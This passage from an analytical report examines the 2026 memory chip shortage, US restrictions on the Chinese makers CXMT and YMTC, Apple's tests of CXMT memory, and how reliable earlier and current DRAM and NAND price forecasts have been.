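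The Entity List restricts sales to the companies on it, so an American toolmaker needs a license to sell YMTC a machine, but a phone company needs no license to buy YMTC's chips. CXMT is not on the list, though a separate export rule already requires licenses for equipment and technology that would help it make advanced chips. The government dropped CXMT from a draft of the list in 2024. According to *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026), an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, officials have since approved adding it but had not published the decision by mid-August.

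Section 5949 will matter most to PC makers. From December 2027, a company that sells the same laptop to households and to the Department of Agriculture would have to keep Chinese chips out of it or build two versions. The government proposed a rule to implement the ban in February 2026.

Reports disagree about whether Apple needs US approval to buy memory chips from CXMT. China Economic Review's *Apple testing CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says Apple would need Washington's approval before working with the company. *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) finds no rule against buying them off the shelf. A likely explanation is the distinction in ChinaTechNews.com's *Lutnick Draws Red Line* (2026) between standardized chips, which need no approval, and customized ones. To order a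 custom chip, Apple might have to send the supplier American technical designs, which can count as an export.

### CXMT's lawsuit

CXMT sued the Pentagon in a federal court in Washington on August 28, 2026, seeking removal from the 1260H list. It argues that the Pentagon acted arbitrarily, without evidence and without due process. CXMT says it makes its chips for civilian and commercial use. It also says they follow the industry's standard civilian specifications, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. The Pentagon told Reuters that it does not comment on litigation, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). Press coverage of the case does not mention a ruling.

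Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, says CXMT's lawsuit against the Pentagon will test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough to make a company military-linked. Shi is encouraged by recent rulings on the sensor maker Hesai, the drone maker DJI and the biotech firm WuXi AppTec, in which judges examined the government's evidence closely (*CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026)). Even so, the same Washington court upheld the Pentagon's listing of both Hesai and DJI in 2025.

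A victory would help CXMT's reputation more than its legal position. American companies can already buy its chips, and the federal purchasing ban in Section 5949 would still apply because it names CXMT directly.

### What PC and phone makers have done

PC makers were the first to consider Chinese memory. Early in 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that HP and Dell were testing whether CXMT's DRAM worked reliably in their machines. Acer and Asus had asked their Chinese manufacturing partners to find locally made chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading PC manufacturers considering using Chinese memory chips*. By June, HP, Dell and the American memory brand Corsair were already adopting Chinese DDR5, according to the headline of Liu (2026), *Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron for homegrown CXMT and YMTC*. But Acer, HP and Asus have reportedly used CXMT memory only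 in some laptops for Asia so far.

Apple has pursued Chinese memory more publicly. In July the Financial Times reported that Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China. By August the tests covered iPhones and MacBooks (Lee 2026, *Apple tests CXMT memory chips as shortage, price pressures persist*), and Apple had also tried chips from YMTC. It held early talks with CXMT about supply. Akhter reports that Apple also asked the US government for assurance that later sanctions would not cut off that supply.

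Micron urged the administration to reject the plan, according to iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then publicly sided with Micron. After touring an Apple factory in Houston in August, he said, "The Trump administration is not in favor of that". Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, would not discuss the trials but said the company had to examine "all options".

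Later that month President Trump was still weighing the request, according to the headline of Yang's *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full* (2026). In September, TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) still described Apple as exploring the idea.

In 2022 Apple planned to buy NAND from YMTC for iPhones, then dropped the plan. Akhter says it did so after the United States put YMTC on the Entity List, but newspapers were already reporting in October 2022, about two months before the listing, that Apple had stopped. Seven senators who wrote to Apple this July credit scrutiny from Congress, which fits those dates better. Political pressure apparently led Apple to drop the plan while the purchase was still legal.

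### What members of Congress demanded

The U.S. Senate's *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC Memory Producers* (2026), which the seven senators sent on July 29, urges Apple to keep CXMT and YMTC chips out of all its products, wherever it sells them. The senators asked Apple to answer seven questions by August 21. They wanted to know what technical information Apple had shared with the Chinese firms, whether those firms had licensed the patents they use, and whether Apple had asked American or allied makers for more supply.

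The signers came from both parties and included Charles Schumer of New York, Mike Crapo and James Risch of Idaho, and Jim Banks of Indiana. All three states are getting Micron or SK hynix plants, so those four have local jobs to defend as well as national security. The letter mentions the workers on these projects.

In the House, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) summarizes three requests:

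- tighter restrictions on YMTC and a fast review of whether to add CXMT to the Entity List
- a ban on using memory from either firm in AI systems, data centers, federal computers and critical infrastructure
- joint action with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep both firms out of allied supply chains

The proposed ban would not cover iPhones or household laptops, although elsewhere in the letter the two lawmakers urge Lutnick to oppose all American purchases of Chinese memory.

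### Whether Chinese chips are cheaper or easier to get

CXMT's DRAM is probably not much cheaper than anyone else's. The senators cite reporting that CXMT charges more than its global competitors in some cases and has raised prices for existing customers. They don't want Apple to buy from CXMT, but the company's accounts support their claim about its prices. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was more than eight times that of a year earlier, according to Akhter, and it made a profit of 33 billion yuan (more than $4.5 billion). No chipmaker can increase its output eightfold in a year, so most of that growth must have come from higher prices.

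Other reports suggest that some buyers do get a better deal. In June, Liu said memory prices in China were relatively stable, and MERICS expected both firms to win European customers with low prices and available stock. A Chinese customer with an established contract may pay less than a new American customer.

In NAND, however, YMTC's average price per bit in the third quarter was about 19% below the industry average by Choi's figures, partly because YMTC sells few server drives.

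The larger problem is that CXMT has little left to sell. Yang reports that its factories are full, which could keep Apple from getting chips even with political approval. CXMT puts Chinese phone makers first, according to *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse* (Zafar, 2026). Nelson Duann, a vice president at Silicon Motion, which makes controller chips for SSDs, says Chinese memory makers receive government support and are expected to serve their home market in return (TechRadar, *SSD expert shares some worrying truths about Chinese chip makers*). CXMT expected supply to stay tight through the second half of 2026, and it has been moving into server memory, which Chinese cloud companies also want (Li, 2026, *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26*).

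Apple would need roughly 11% of CXMT's output for the iPhones it sells in China. This rough estimate assumes that Apple sells 45 million iPhones a year there, each with 12 gigabytes of DRAM, which comes to about 4.3 billion gigabits. At the average price of $1.90 per gigabit, CXMT's third-quarter revenue corresponds to about 38 billion gigabits a year. CXMT could supply Apple's share only by turning away Chinese customers or waiting for new production lines.

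DDR4 may be easier to find, if Acer's chief executive is right that Chinese output has created an oversupply. That would not help Apple much, because its phones need LPDDR5X.

### Would buying from CXMT lower prices?

Supporters of buying argue that more supply lowers prices. ChinaTalk offers what it calls a naive calculation, in which full access to CXMT would raise the supply of conventional DRAM by more than 25%. But CXMT already sells its chips to companies such as Xiaomi, Lenovo and Alibaba Cloud. If Apple buys 100 chips that Xiaomi would have bought, Xiaomi has to look for 100 elsewhere, perhaps from Samsung, and the world's total supply stays the same. The memory in all iPhones sold in China is also only about 1% of the world's DRAM.

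ChinaTalk accepts that American buyers would get few chips and expects most of the benefit to come from bargaining power. Once Apple has approved CXMT's memory, it can threaten to move some orders there unless Samsung lowers its price. That threat is hard to believe while CXMT reportedly has no spare capacity, and Samsung has other customers waiting. It would be more effective in a year or two, when more Chinese factories are open and demand may be weaker.

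The essay roughly estimates that price increases over the following months could be 5 to 15% smaller. The wording better fits a reduction in the increase itself, but it could also mean that the final price would be 5 to 15% lower. If a $48 chip is about to rise 15%, to $55.20, making the $7.20 increase 5 to 15% smaller saves $0.36 to $1.08 per chip, or about $3 to $9 on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Lowering the final price by 5 to 15% saves the laptop maker about $22 to $66.

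ChinaTalk also hoped that competition from CXMT would push the big three back toward long-term contracts with fixed prices. Many of the new long-term agreements already have price ceilings, which give large buyers some of the protection that fixed prices would, without any help from CXMT.

### Are consumer devices too ordinary to worry about?

Apple argues that makers of nonsensitive consumer electronics should be free to use these chips. A phone's DRAM holds passwords and messages while the owner is using them, but it only stores data and returns it to the processor. It cannot connect to the internet by itself, so a chip built to spy would need another part of the phone to send the data out. A chip built to fail on command would be a more practical attack, though its maker would struggle to target a particular person because identical chips go into millions of devices.

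An SSD carries more risk than a DRAM chip because it keeps data without power and has a controller that runs its own software. A PC maker can reduce the risk by buying only the NAND from YMTC, using a controller from another company and encrypting the data before it reaches the NAND.

Sobolik says both firms pose data security and espionage risks to American defense supply chains. The senators asked Apple what data the chips, or CXMT's staff, could collect. Neither the senators nor Akhter cites a case of tampering with a CXMT chip, though Akhter's argument doesn't depend on one. The risk of tampering is a good reason to keep the chips out of military equipment and power stations, but a weak one for keeping them out of a phone sold in Shanghai.

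### Could sales stay inside China?

Apple's proposal would use CXMT's memory only in devices sold in China. Americans could still benefit, because the Samsung chips that Apple no longer needs for Chinese iPhones could go into iPhones sold in the US. The restriction is also practical, since Apple already makes a separate version of the iPhone for mainland China, with two physical SIM card slots.

The senators do not expect the limit to last. Once CXMT's chip has passed Apple's tests, they write, using it worldwide is "a single procurement decision away". This is true, but a written license condition or a new law could prevent that decision. Their other objection, that CXMT would gain the same revenue and prestige wherever Apple sold the phone, is harder to answer.

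CXMT has already gained some of that prestige. Akhter quotes a Citi analyst who called Apple's mere interest "a strong validation of CXMT's product reliability". Blocking the purchase now would deny CXMT the orders but could not undo that validation.

### Dependence and sudden sanctions

Akhter fears that Apple would become dependent on CXMT, as it did on Chinese assembly plants. By 2015 Apple was investing $55 billion a year in its Chinese supply chain, according to Patrick McGee's book *Apple in China*, which Akhter cites. Beijing then had considerable power over the company. In 2018 Apple moved its mainland users' iCloud data and encryption keys to a state-owned operator, and in 2024 it removed Western messaging apps from its Chinese app store the same day regulators ordered it to.

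Memory is easier to replace than an assembly network. DDR5 and LPDDR5X follow common standards, so a company that has approved chips from both Samsung and CXMT can switch between them as long as Samsung has chips to sell, which it may not during a shortage. A company that gave up its Samsung contract to save money could lose its priority for Samsung's chips, then be left without a supplier if Beijing stopped CXMT's exports.

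The US government could also interrupt the supply. If the Commerce Department added CXMT to the Entity List, Apple could still legally buy its chips, but CXMT might lose access to American machines, parts and servicing. Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM maker, stopped production within five months of being added to the list in 2018. The Chinese chipmakers SMIC and YMTC kept producing after they were added, so the effect is hard to predict. A buyer should assume it could lose this supplier at short notice.

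China might also retaliate, possibly against Micron, if the United States listed CXMT. It already barred operators of its critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products in 2023, a step many people saw as a response to American export controls.

Patents create another risk. Former Samsung employees have been accused of stealing DRAM technology and leaking it to CXMT. If a rival persuaded an American court or trade agency that CXMT's chips infringed its patents, the government could block imports of devices that contain them. Devices sold only in China would not be affected.

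### Money for a military-linked firm

Moolenaar and Whitesides write that each purchase would "directly subsidize" the Chinese military's development of memory technology. Their argument depends on CXMT's ties to the military, which CXMT disputes in its lawsuit. The state's role as an investor is clearer. State-owned shareholders held more than 35% of CXMT before its stock market listing, and the city of Hefei financed the company when private investors would not, according to Akhter.

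Even so, Apple's orders may add little to CXMT's income while CXMT can sell everything it makes. If Apple pays $48 for a chip that Xiaomi would have bought for $46, CXMT gains $2. It would gain far more in a slump, when a production line could sit idle without Apple's order.

Apple could also give CXMT technical help. To use CXMT's LPDDR5X in an iPhone, Apple's engineers would work with the company on heat, consistency and reliability. ChinaTalk admits that CXMT could apply what it learned to HBM for AI, but argues that Apple would add only a little because Chinese phone and cloud companies already make similar demands.

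ChinaTalk suggests that buying Chinese memory could also benefit American security by giving CXMT a reason to make less HBM. At current prices, conventional DRAM earns more than HBM unless HBM yields reach about 60%, and CXMT's yields are well below that. More foreign orders for conventional DRAM might therefore lead CXMT to give 15% of its capacity to HBM instead of 20%. ChinaTalk concedes that this is speculative. Beijing wants HBM for its own AI chips, and CXMT is likely to comply because the state holds such a large stake in it.

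### Harm to Micron, Samsung and SK hynix

At their current profit margins, the established makers could lose some Apple orders without much harm. Akhter is more concerned about the next slump. In 1995 ten companies held about 80% of the DRAM market. Most have since left it, including NEC, Hitachi and IBM. Two later makers, Qimonda in Germany and Elpida in Japan, went bankrupt despite being offered or given public money.

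CXMT lost $1.2 billion in 2024 and kept expanding, which suggests its owners will tolerate losses that would alarm Micron's shareholders. If CXMT cuts prices below cost in the next slump, Micron may have to delay the American factories that the government is subsidizing. Akhter wants Washington to refuse Apple's request and put CXMT on the Entity List now, before that happens.

The danger is real, but Apple's purchases would play a limited part in it. CXMT has grown this large by selling mainly to Chinese customers, and it will keep building factories with or without an American buyer. Adding CXMT to the Entity List would slow it more than a refusal by Apple would, because the listing would restrict the machines it needs for new factories. The listing would also reduce the world's memory supply during a shortage, an effect that Akhter's article does not estimate.

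Akhter, a data center attorney at Microsoft who is writing personally, notes that Microsoft gains from cheap and plentiful memory. The article's near-term policy therefore runs against Microsoft's interest. Micron's opposition deserves more suspicion, since Micron sells the chips that CXMT's would replace.

### How far a company should go

ChinaTalk and Akhter agree that CXMT's factories are at full capacity and cannot quickly ease the shortage for American buyers. But ChinaTalk thinks CXMT is held back mainly by its technology, so American money would not help it catch up while export controls keep the best machines out of China. Akhter thinks it is held back mainly by a lack of capital, because a maker with enough money to survive every slump will eventually outlast better rivals.

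Both views could be partly right. CXMT may stay three generations behind in technology and still take over much of the market for conventional DRAM, where many customers do not need the newest process. ChinaTalk argues that the big three will always make conventional DRAM, partly because this helps them improve the processes they use for HBM. But they may still make too little of it for phone and PC makers, as they have in 2026.

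ChinaTalk supports buying Chinese memory only for products sold in China, and suggests that Washington could permit this now and "slam the door later". The two parts of this plan conflict, because few companies would bother to approve a new chip if the government had already announced that it would end the trade. Samsung would also have less reason to fear a rival that US companies would later have to stop buying from.

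For a company like Apple or HP, buying a small amount of CXMT memory for devices sold in China is defensible. It would expose few American users to risk and let the company learn whether the chips are reliable, though it would probably not save much money. Using CXMT memory in products sold worldwide would bring all the risks of sanctions, patents and federal purchasing rules, and the company might not even get the supply. An American PC maker with large government sales has the least reason to buy from CXMT.

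European companies face the same choice, but MERICS notes that Europe, unlike the US, has no domestic memory production and that the European Chips Act, which supports chip factories, concentrates on logic and power chips. European carmakers and machine builders mostly need older kinds of memory, which Chinese firms are making more of. MERICS warns them against moving whole product lines to Chinese chips, citing the dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands whose deliveries to carmakers stopped suddenly in 2025. It advises companies to build up stocks and keep Western memory certified and in use.

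## When the shortage might ease

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will ease range from 2027 to about 2030. Part of the disagreement comes from using "ease" for four different events:

- prices rise more slowly
- prices stop rising
- prices fall
- buyers receive everything they order at the agreed price

Han reported in late October 2026 that DRAM price growth had slowed sharply but shortages were getting worse, and that industry sources expected the shortfall to widen in 2027.

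Price ceilings in long-term agreements help explain how price increases can slow while the shortage worsens. Suppose buyers want 100 chips, makers ship 95, and all prices rise 15%. In the next quarter, buyers want 110 and makers ship 99, but half of those chips have reached their price ceilings. If the other half go up 12%, the average price rises only 6%, even though the shortfall has grown from 5 chips to 11.

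Spot prices can also fall for some time while contract prices keep rising toward them. 권 reports that on November 27 the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on the spot market, down 0.7% from the previous reading, and the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $42.71, down about 1%. The DDR5 chip was still 26% above its September contract price, and the DDR4 chip was 55% above its October contract price.

### TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 and 2028

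TrendForce's latest DRAM forecasts for 2027 come from a presentation in Seoul on November 18, which EconoTimes covered. Its latest NAND forecasts for 2027 come from a November 25 release, which 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) summarizes. Each figure is the change in contract prices from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +8–13% |
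| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | 0 to −5% |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | Falling |
| Q3 2027 | 0 to +5% | Falling |
| Q4 2027 | 0 to +5% | Falling |
| Q1 2028 | Falling | |

If the DDR5 chip that cost $48 in September 2026 followed this path, it would cost between $57 and $72 at the end of 2027. At the low end, almost all the increase would come by mid-2027.

TrendForce still expects DRAM revenue to grow 69% in 2027 despite such small price increases, because most of that growth comes from increases that have already happened. The forecast implies revenue of about $680 billion in 2026, including roughly $236 billion in the fourth quarter. If revenue stayed at the fourth-quarter level throughout 2027, the annual total would be 39% higher than in 2026.

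すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) details the reasons for the slowdown that TrendForce gave in its November 27 release. Since early in the fourth quarter, memory buyers and sellers have been reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, and DRAM purchasing has slowed slightly. They are unsure how the US midterm results will affect data center construction, and Nvidia may change how it helps finance neoclouds. A new US export rule restricts advanced chips for data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. PC and phone makers also have little room to absorb further price increases.

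TrendForce nevertheless expects DRAM to remain in short supply throughout 2027. In its main scenario, contract prices for every type of DRAM start to fall in the first quarter of 2028. By then, makers will have raised output strongly for two years, and TrendForce expects server shipments to grow more slowly.

In TrendForce's pessimistic scenario, server makers cut orders and use up their stocks, neoclouds invest less or merge, and the US tightens export rules further. Conventional DRAM prices then start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028. That is only one quarter earlier than in the base case, so the scenarios differ more in how far prices fall than in when the decline starts. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) describes only these two scenarios, and neither covers stronger-than-expected demand, although TrendForce underestimated the boom several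 times over the past year.

The NAND shortage should ease a year before the DRAM shortage because NAND supply is growing quickly and fewer buyers are competing for it. TrendForce expects makers to invest $29.9 billion in NAND in 2027, up 26.7%, and to supply 25 to 30% more bits, 권 reports. Much of the extra output will come from chips with more layers and from cells that store four bits each. Phone and PC makers are also fitting less storage in each device. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that this reduces demand for flash even if they sell just as many devices. If a laptop's price stays the same but its SSD shrinks from a terabyte to 512 gigabytes, the buyer pays more per gigabyte and may not benefit from cheaper flash.

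TrendForce has already moved its forecast for NAND earlier. In July, its *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) forecast that tight supply would end in the second half of 2027. By November, TrendForce expected NAND prices to be flat or falling from January 2027.

Memory would not become cheap soon after prices began to fall. If the DDR5 chip cost $60 at the end of 2027 and lost 10% a quarter after that, it would still cost about $26 at the end of 2029. At that rate, it would take more than four years to return to its October 2025 price of $8.70. Prices have sometimes fallen much faster in past slumps.

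### TrendForce's report of November 6

TechRadar, citing a report dated November 6, wrote on November 11 that TrendForce expected DRAM price increases to "gain further momentum in the first quarter of 2027". On November 18, TrendForce forecast that price increases for conventional DRAM would slow from 10–15% in the fourth quarter to 5–10% in the first. If "momentum" means faster increases, the two forecasts conflict for conventional DRAM.

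Both could be right if the earlier report covered all DRAM. Makers usually set HBM prices a year at a time, so a large increase could arrive in January. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects contract prices, including HBM, to rise 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter of 2026. But if HBM makes up 11% of DRAM revenue and conventional prices rise 7.5% in the first quarter, HBM prices would have to double just for overall DRAM prices to keep rising at that pace.

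TrendForce more likely changed its mind. On July 30 it still expected DRAM prices to keep climbing in 2027, but in November it cut its revenue forecasts for DRAM and NAND. It also lowered its fourth-quarter forecast for NAND prices from 15–20% to 8–13%. A third possibility is that the November 6 report covered only one product, such as server DRAM. TechRadar's summary does not name any product. For conventional DRAM, the forecasts of November 18, 25 and 27 are the better guide because they are more recent and agree with one another.

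TechRadar also observed that almost nobody in the supply chain was forecasting a fall in prices. Sixteen days later, TrendForce forecast one for DRAM.

### Other forecasts and who benefits from them

*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) compares TrendForce's dates with those of the memory makers. Samsung said in October that the shortage would last through 2028, because new factories and machines take time. SK hynix gave no end date but said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation.

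These statements conflict with TrendForce's forecast less than the headline suggests. SK hynix can be sold out in 2029 even if prices have been falling for a year, because reserved volume does not always come with a fixed price. Samsung's forecast is harder to reconcile with TrendForce's, since makers rarely cut prices across all products during a shortage.

Some other forecasters expect relief sooner. In September, the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as makers expand DRAM capacity and demand shifts (Chiang, 2026). Counterpoint expects smaller price increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices around the middle of the year. But in June, IDC expected shortages in important parts of the market to last beyond 2027.

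| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest in being believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | October 2026 | Shortage through 2028 | Customers sign long contracts and pay more |
| SK hynix | October 2026 | DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029 | Same as Samsung |
| Team Group | November 2026 | Shortage worsens until mid-2027 or the end of 2027 (accounts differ); no balance before the second half of 2028 | Its stock gains value and customers order sooner |
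| Transcend | November 2026 | Prices level off, with little chance of a fall | Customers do not wait for lower prices |
| Intel's chief executive | By late 2026 | Two to three more years of shortage | Explains weak PC sales, but Intel loses from the shortage |
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | Stable prices around mid-2027 | No clear interest in either direction |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | DRAM prices fall from early 2028 | No clear interest in either direction |
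| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | Smaller gap in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 | No clear interest in either direction |

Team Group's chief executive said there was "no downward price trend whatsoever", according to Tom's Hardware, which reported that the shortage would worsen until the end of 2027. Other accounts of the forecast say mid-2027. A module maker that predicted falling prices would give its customers a reason to delay buying. Transcend's chairman, who runs a similar business, sees little room for further increases, and this incentive makes the first half of the Transcend forecast more believable than the second.

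Intel's forecast would put the end of the shortage between late 2028 and late 2029, but TechRadar carries it only as a headline, without reasons. Intel sells processors for the PCs that people are not buying because memory is expensive, so it has little to gain by exaggerating the shortage.

Market researchers sell their reports to both chipmakers and chip buyers, so they have no obvious reason to favor either side. But they collect much of their price information from companies that do.

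Even independent forecasters disagree widely about memory revenue. Gartner (2026) predicted in August that it would total $837 billion in 2026 and $1.08 trillion in 2027. TrendForce's November forecasts imply about $1 trillion and $1.57 trillion. Gartner's forecast is three months older, but that can hardly explain a gap of almost $500 billion for 2027.

### What the forecasts depend on

The biggest uncertainty is how much cloud companies will spend on AI. In August, TrendForce expected the large cloud companies' capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and memory's share of it to grow from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $93 on memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 on memory. Spending on everything else, such as processors, buildings and power, would fall from $105 to $95.

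That combination is hard to believe, because a company has little use for more memory without more processors to go with it. Either memory prices must rise less than TrendForce expected in August, or the cloud companies must raise their budgets again. In July, TrendForce noted that some of them already had negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in, and called the effect of memory prices on their investment plans a key variable to watch.

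The shortage may also be smaller than its effect on prices suggests. In the same July report, TrendForce estimated that DRAM supply would fall only 1 to 2% short of demand in 2026. If makers raise output by 25% in a year, as SK hynix expects, they add about 2% a month, so the shortfall would equal about one month's growth in supply. A modest drop in demand could therefore end it.

Neoclouds could cause such a drop. Kim Yong-kwan, a president in Samsung's chip division, said on November 18 that they make up only about 8% of the market and that financial trouble at a few of them poses a limited threat to AI's growth. If Kim meant 8% of memory demand, a one-quarter cut in neoclouds' purchases would reduce that demand by about 2%, as much as TrendForce's estimate of the entire DRAM shortfall.

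However, other buyers might take that memory, as North American cloud companies did when Chinese ones cut their orders. SK hynix says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, which is inconsistent with a shortfall of 2%. TrendForce probably counts demand after buyers have adjusted to high prices and small allocations. Many of those buyers would order more if they could, which would delay any fall in prices.

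A further fall in phone and PC sales would free more memory for servers. If servers take 60% of DRAM in 2027, a 10% cut in all other purchases would free 4% of the world's supply. But TrendForce already assumes another year of falling phone and PC shipments, so they would have to fall further than it assumes for the shortage to ease sooner than it forecasts.

Most of the large DRAM projects are not due to start production until 2027 or 2028, and factory delays would prolong the shortage. TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) already said that significant output from new DRAM factories was delayed. If the 2027 factories are delayed another six months, a price fall in early 2028 would depend even more on weaker server demand.

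Chinese output matters most for NAND. 권 reports that YMTC has become more flexible in price negotiations, which suggests that its customers now have alternatives. In DRAM, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (December 3, 2025) forecast that CXMT's output would grow much faster than the industry's. CXMT has about 9% of DRAM revenue, so a 50% increase in its output would add very roughly 4 or 5% to world supply. Tighter American controls on CXMT's equipment could prevent that increase.

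The price ceilings in long-term agreements slow the rise in average prices without adding any memory, so prices could level off in 2027 even if memory were still as hard to get.

### Will the boom end in a glut?

Howell's article for CSIS lists future overcapacity among the questions the AI memory boom raises. The industry's history gives good reason to expect it. The three big makers are building factories that will open within about two years of one another, as they did in earlier booms. Buyers who stockpiled memory during the shortage could stop ordering just as the new output arrives.

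The makers will have enough money to overbuild. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, and to have $1.3 trillion left after investment and other costs, enough for 65 more factories at $20 billion each. Much of that money will go to shareholders instead, but CXMT's owners may keep expanding the company even if its rivals hold back. Sigmaintell expects the market to grow through 2028 and sees a possible downturn in 2029 as AI applications change.

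The opposing case is that AI has ended the old cycle. IDC's Soo Kyoum Kim writes that memory is "no longer a cyclical commodity" (IDC). Demand used to rise and fall with the seasons and with phone and PC replacement cycles. Kim argues that AI demand accumulates because companies tend to keep running the AI services they adopt, and each new service needs more memory.

There could still be a glut even if Kim is right that AI demand will not fall back. Makers plan to raise output by about a quarter a year, so demand has to grow about as fast to absorb it. For example, if supply grows from 98 to 122 units while demand grows from 100 to 110, a shortage of 2 becomes a surplus of 12.

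Long-term agreements are a stronger reason to expect a milder slump. Buyers have committed to purchases years ahead, often at a minimum price. But agreements that cover half of the market leave the other half to absorb any surplus. If total demand falls to 10% below supply and the committed half buys as planned, demand in the other half falls 20% short of supply. Prices there would drop steeply. PC makers and module makers, which are now among the last to be supplied, would then get cheap memory while some cloud companies were still paying their agreed minimum prices.

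The long-term agreements could also make overcapacity worse. A maker that has sold half its output years in advance takes less risk when it builds another factory, and it may build too many factories if it expects all its customers to renew. The agreements will probably do more to protect makers' income in the next slump than to prevent a slump.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Memory prices were falling at the end of 2024, and I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* reported that TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to fall 8 to 13% in the first quarter of 2025. Less than a year later, memory makers had almost no stock left.

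In the July 23 issue of its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025), TrendForce expected DRAM to get cheaper in the first half of 2026. By the September 10 issue, it expected a smaller fall. In early October, its *2026 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) predicted widespread increases instead.

Its later forecasts were right about the direction but far too low. On October 29, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast for that quarter from 8–13% to 18–23% and warned that it might go higher. On November 13, DRAMeXchange's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast modest growth in investment. In January, TrendForce forecast total memory revenue of $551.6 billion for 2026. The table compares these forecasts with the best available estimates of what happened.

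| Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | DRAM contract prices likely to fall in the first half of 2026 | Wrong; they nearly tripled |
| September 2025 | A smaller fall in the same period | Wrong |
| Early October 2025 | DRAM and NAND prices rise in 2026 | Right |
| Late October 2025 | Conventional DRAM up 18–23% in Q4 2025 | Too low; TrendForce soon raised it to 45–50%, and Samsung's average price rose about 40% |
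| November 2025 | Investment grows modestly in 2026, with little effect on output | Too low for Samsung, whose chip investment rose about 60%; right that new factories would add little |
| January 2026 | Memory revenue of $551.6 billion in 2026 | Far too low; about $1 trillion |

The January forecast was least accurate for NAND. I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* puts 2026 NAND revenue at $147.3 billion, less than half of the roughly $325 billion that TrendForce's latest numbers imply. By May, TrendForce had raised its estimate for all memory by 61%, to $889.3 billion (*Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand*, 2026), but that was still too low.

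In October 2025, when most attention was still on HBM, TrendForce did correctly predict that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in 2026.

Others also predicted relief too early. TrendForce reported that when retail DDR5 prices dipped in early 2026, the economist Bai Wenxi suggested that 16-gigabyte modules might return to normal prices by the end of the year. But in September the chips in such a module cost more than five times as much as in October 2025. According to IDC, many people in the chip industry also expected some relief at the start of 2026.

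The memory makers did not foresee the shortage either. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 HBM3E purchases in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and that early prices were significantly lower than in 2025. The market turned in sellers' favor within months. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron know their own order books better than anyone, yet they offered low prices just before a historic boom, so their forecasts for 2028 and 2029 deserve no more trust than TrendForce's.

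Price forecasts for the next quarter have usually been right about the direction, but those for six months or a year ahead have sometimes missed a complete reversal. NAND prices will probably stop rising in early 2027, as forecast, because spot prices and orders are already falling. In TrendForce's main scenario, DRAM prices first fall more than a year from now, but that could easily happen two or three quarters earlier or later.
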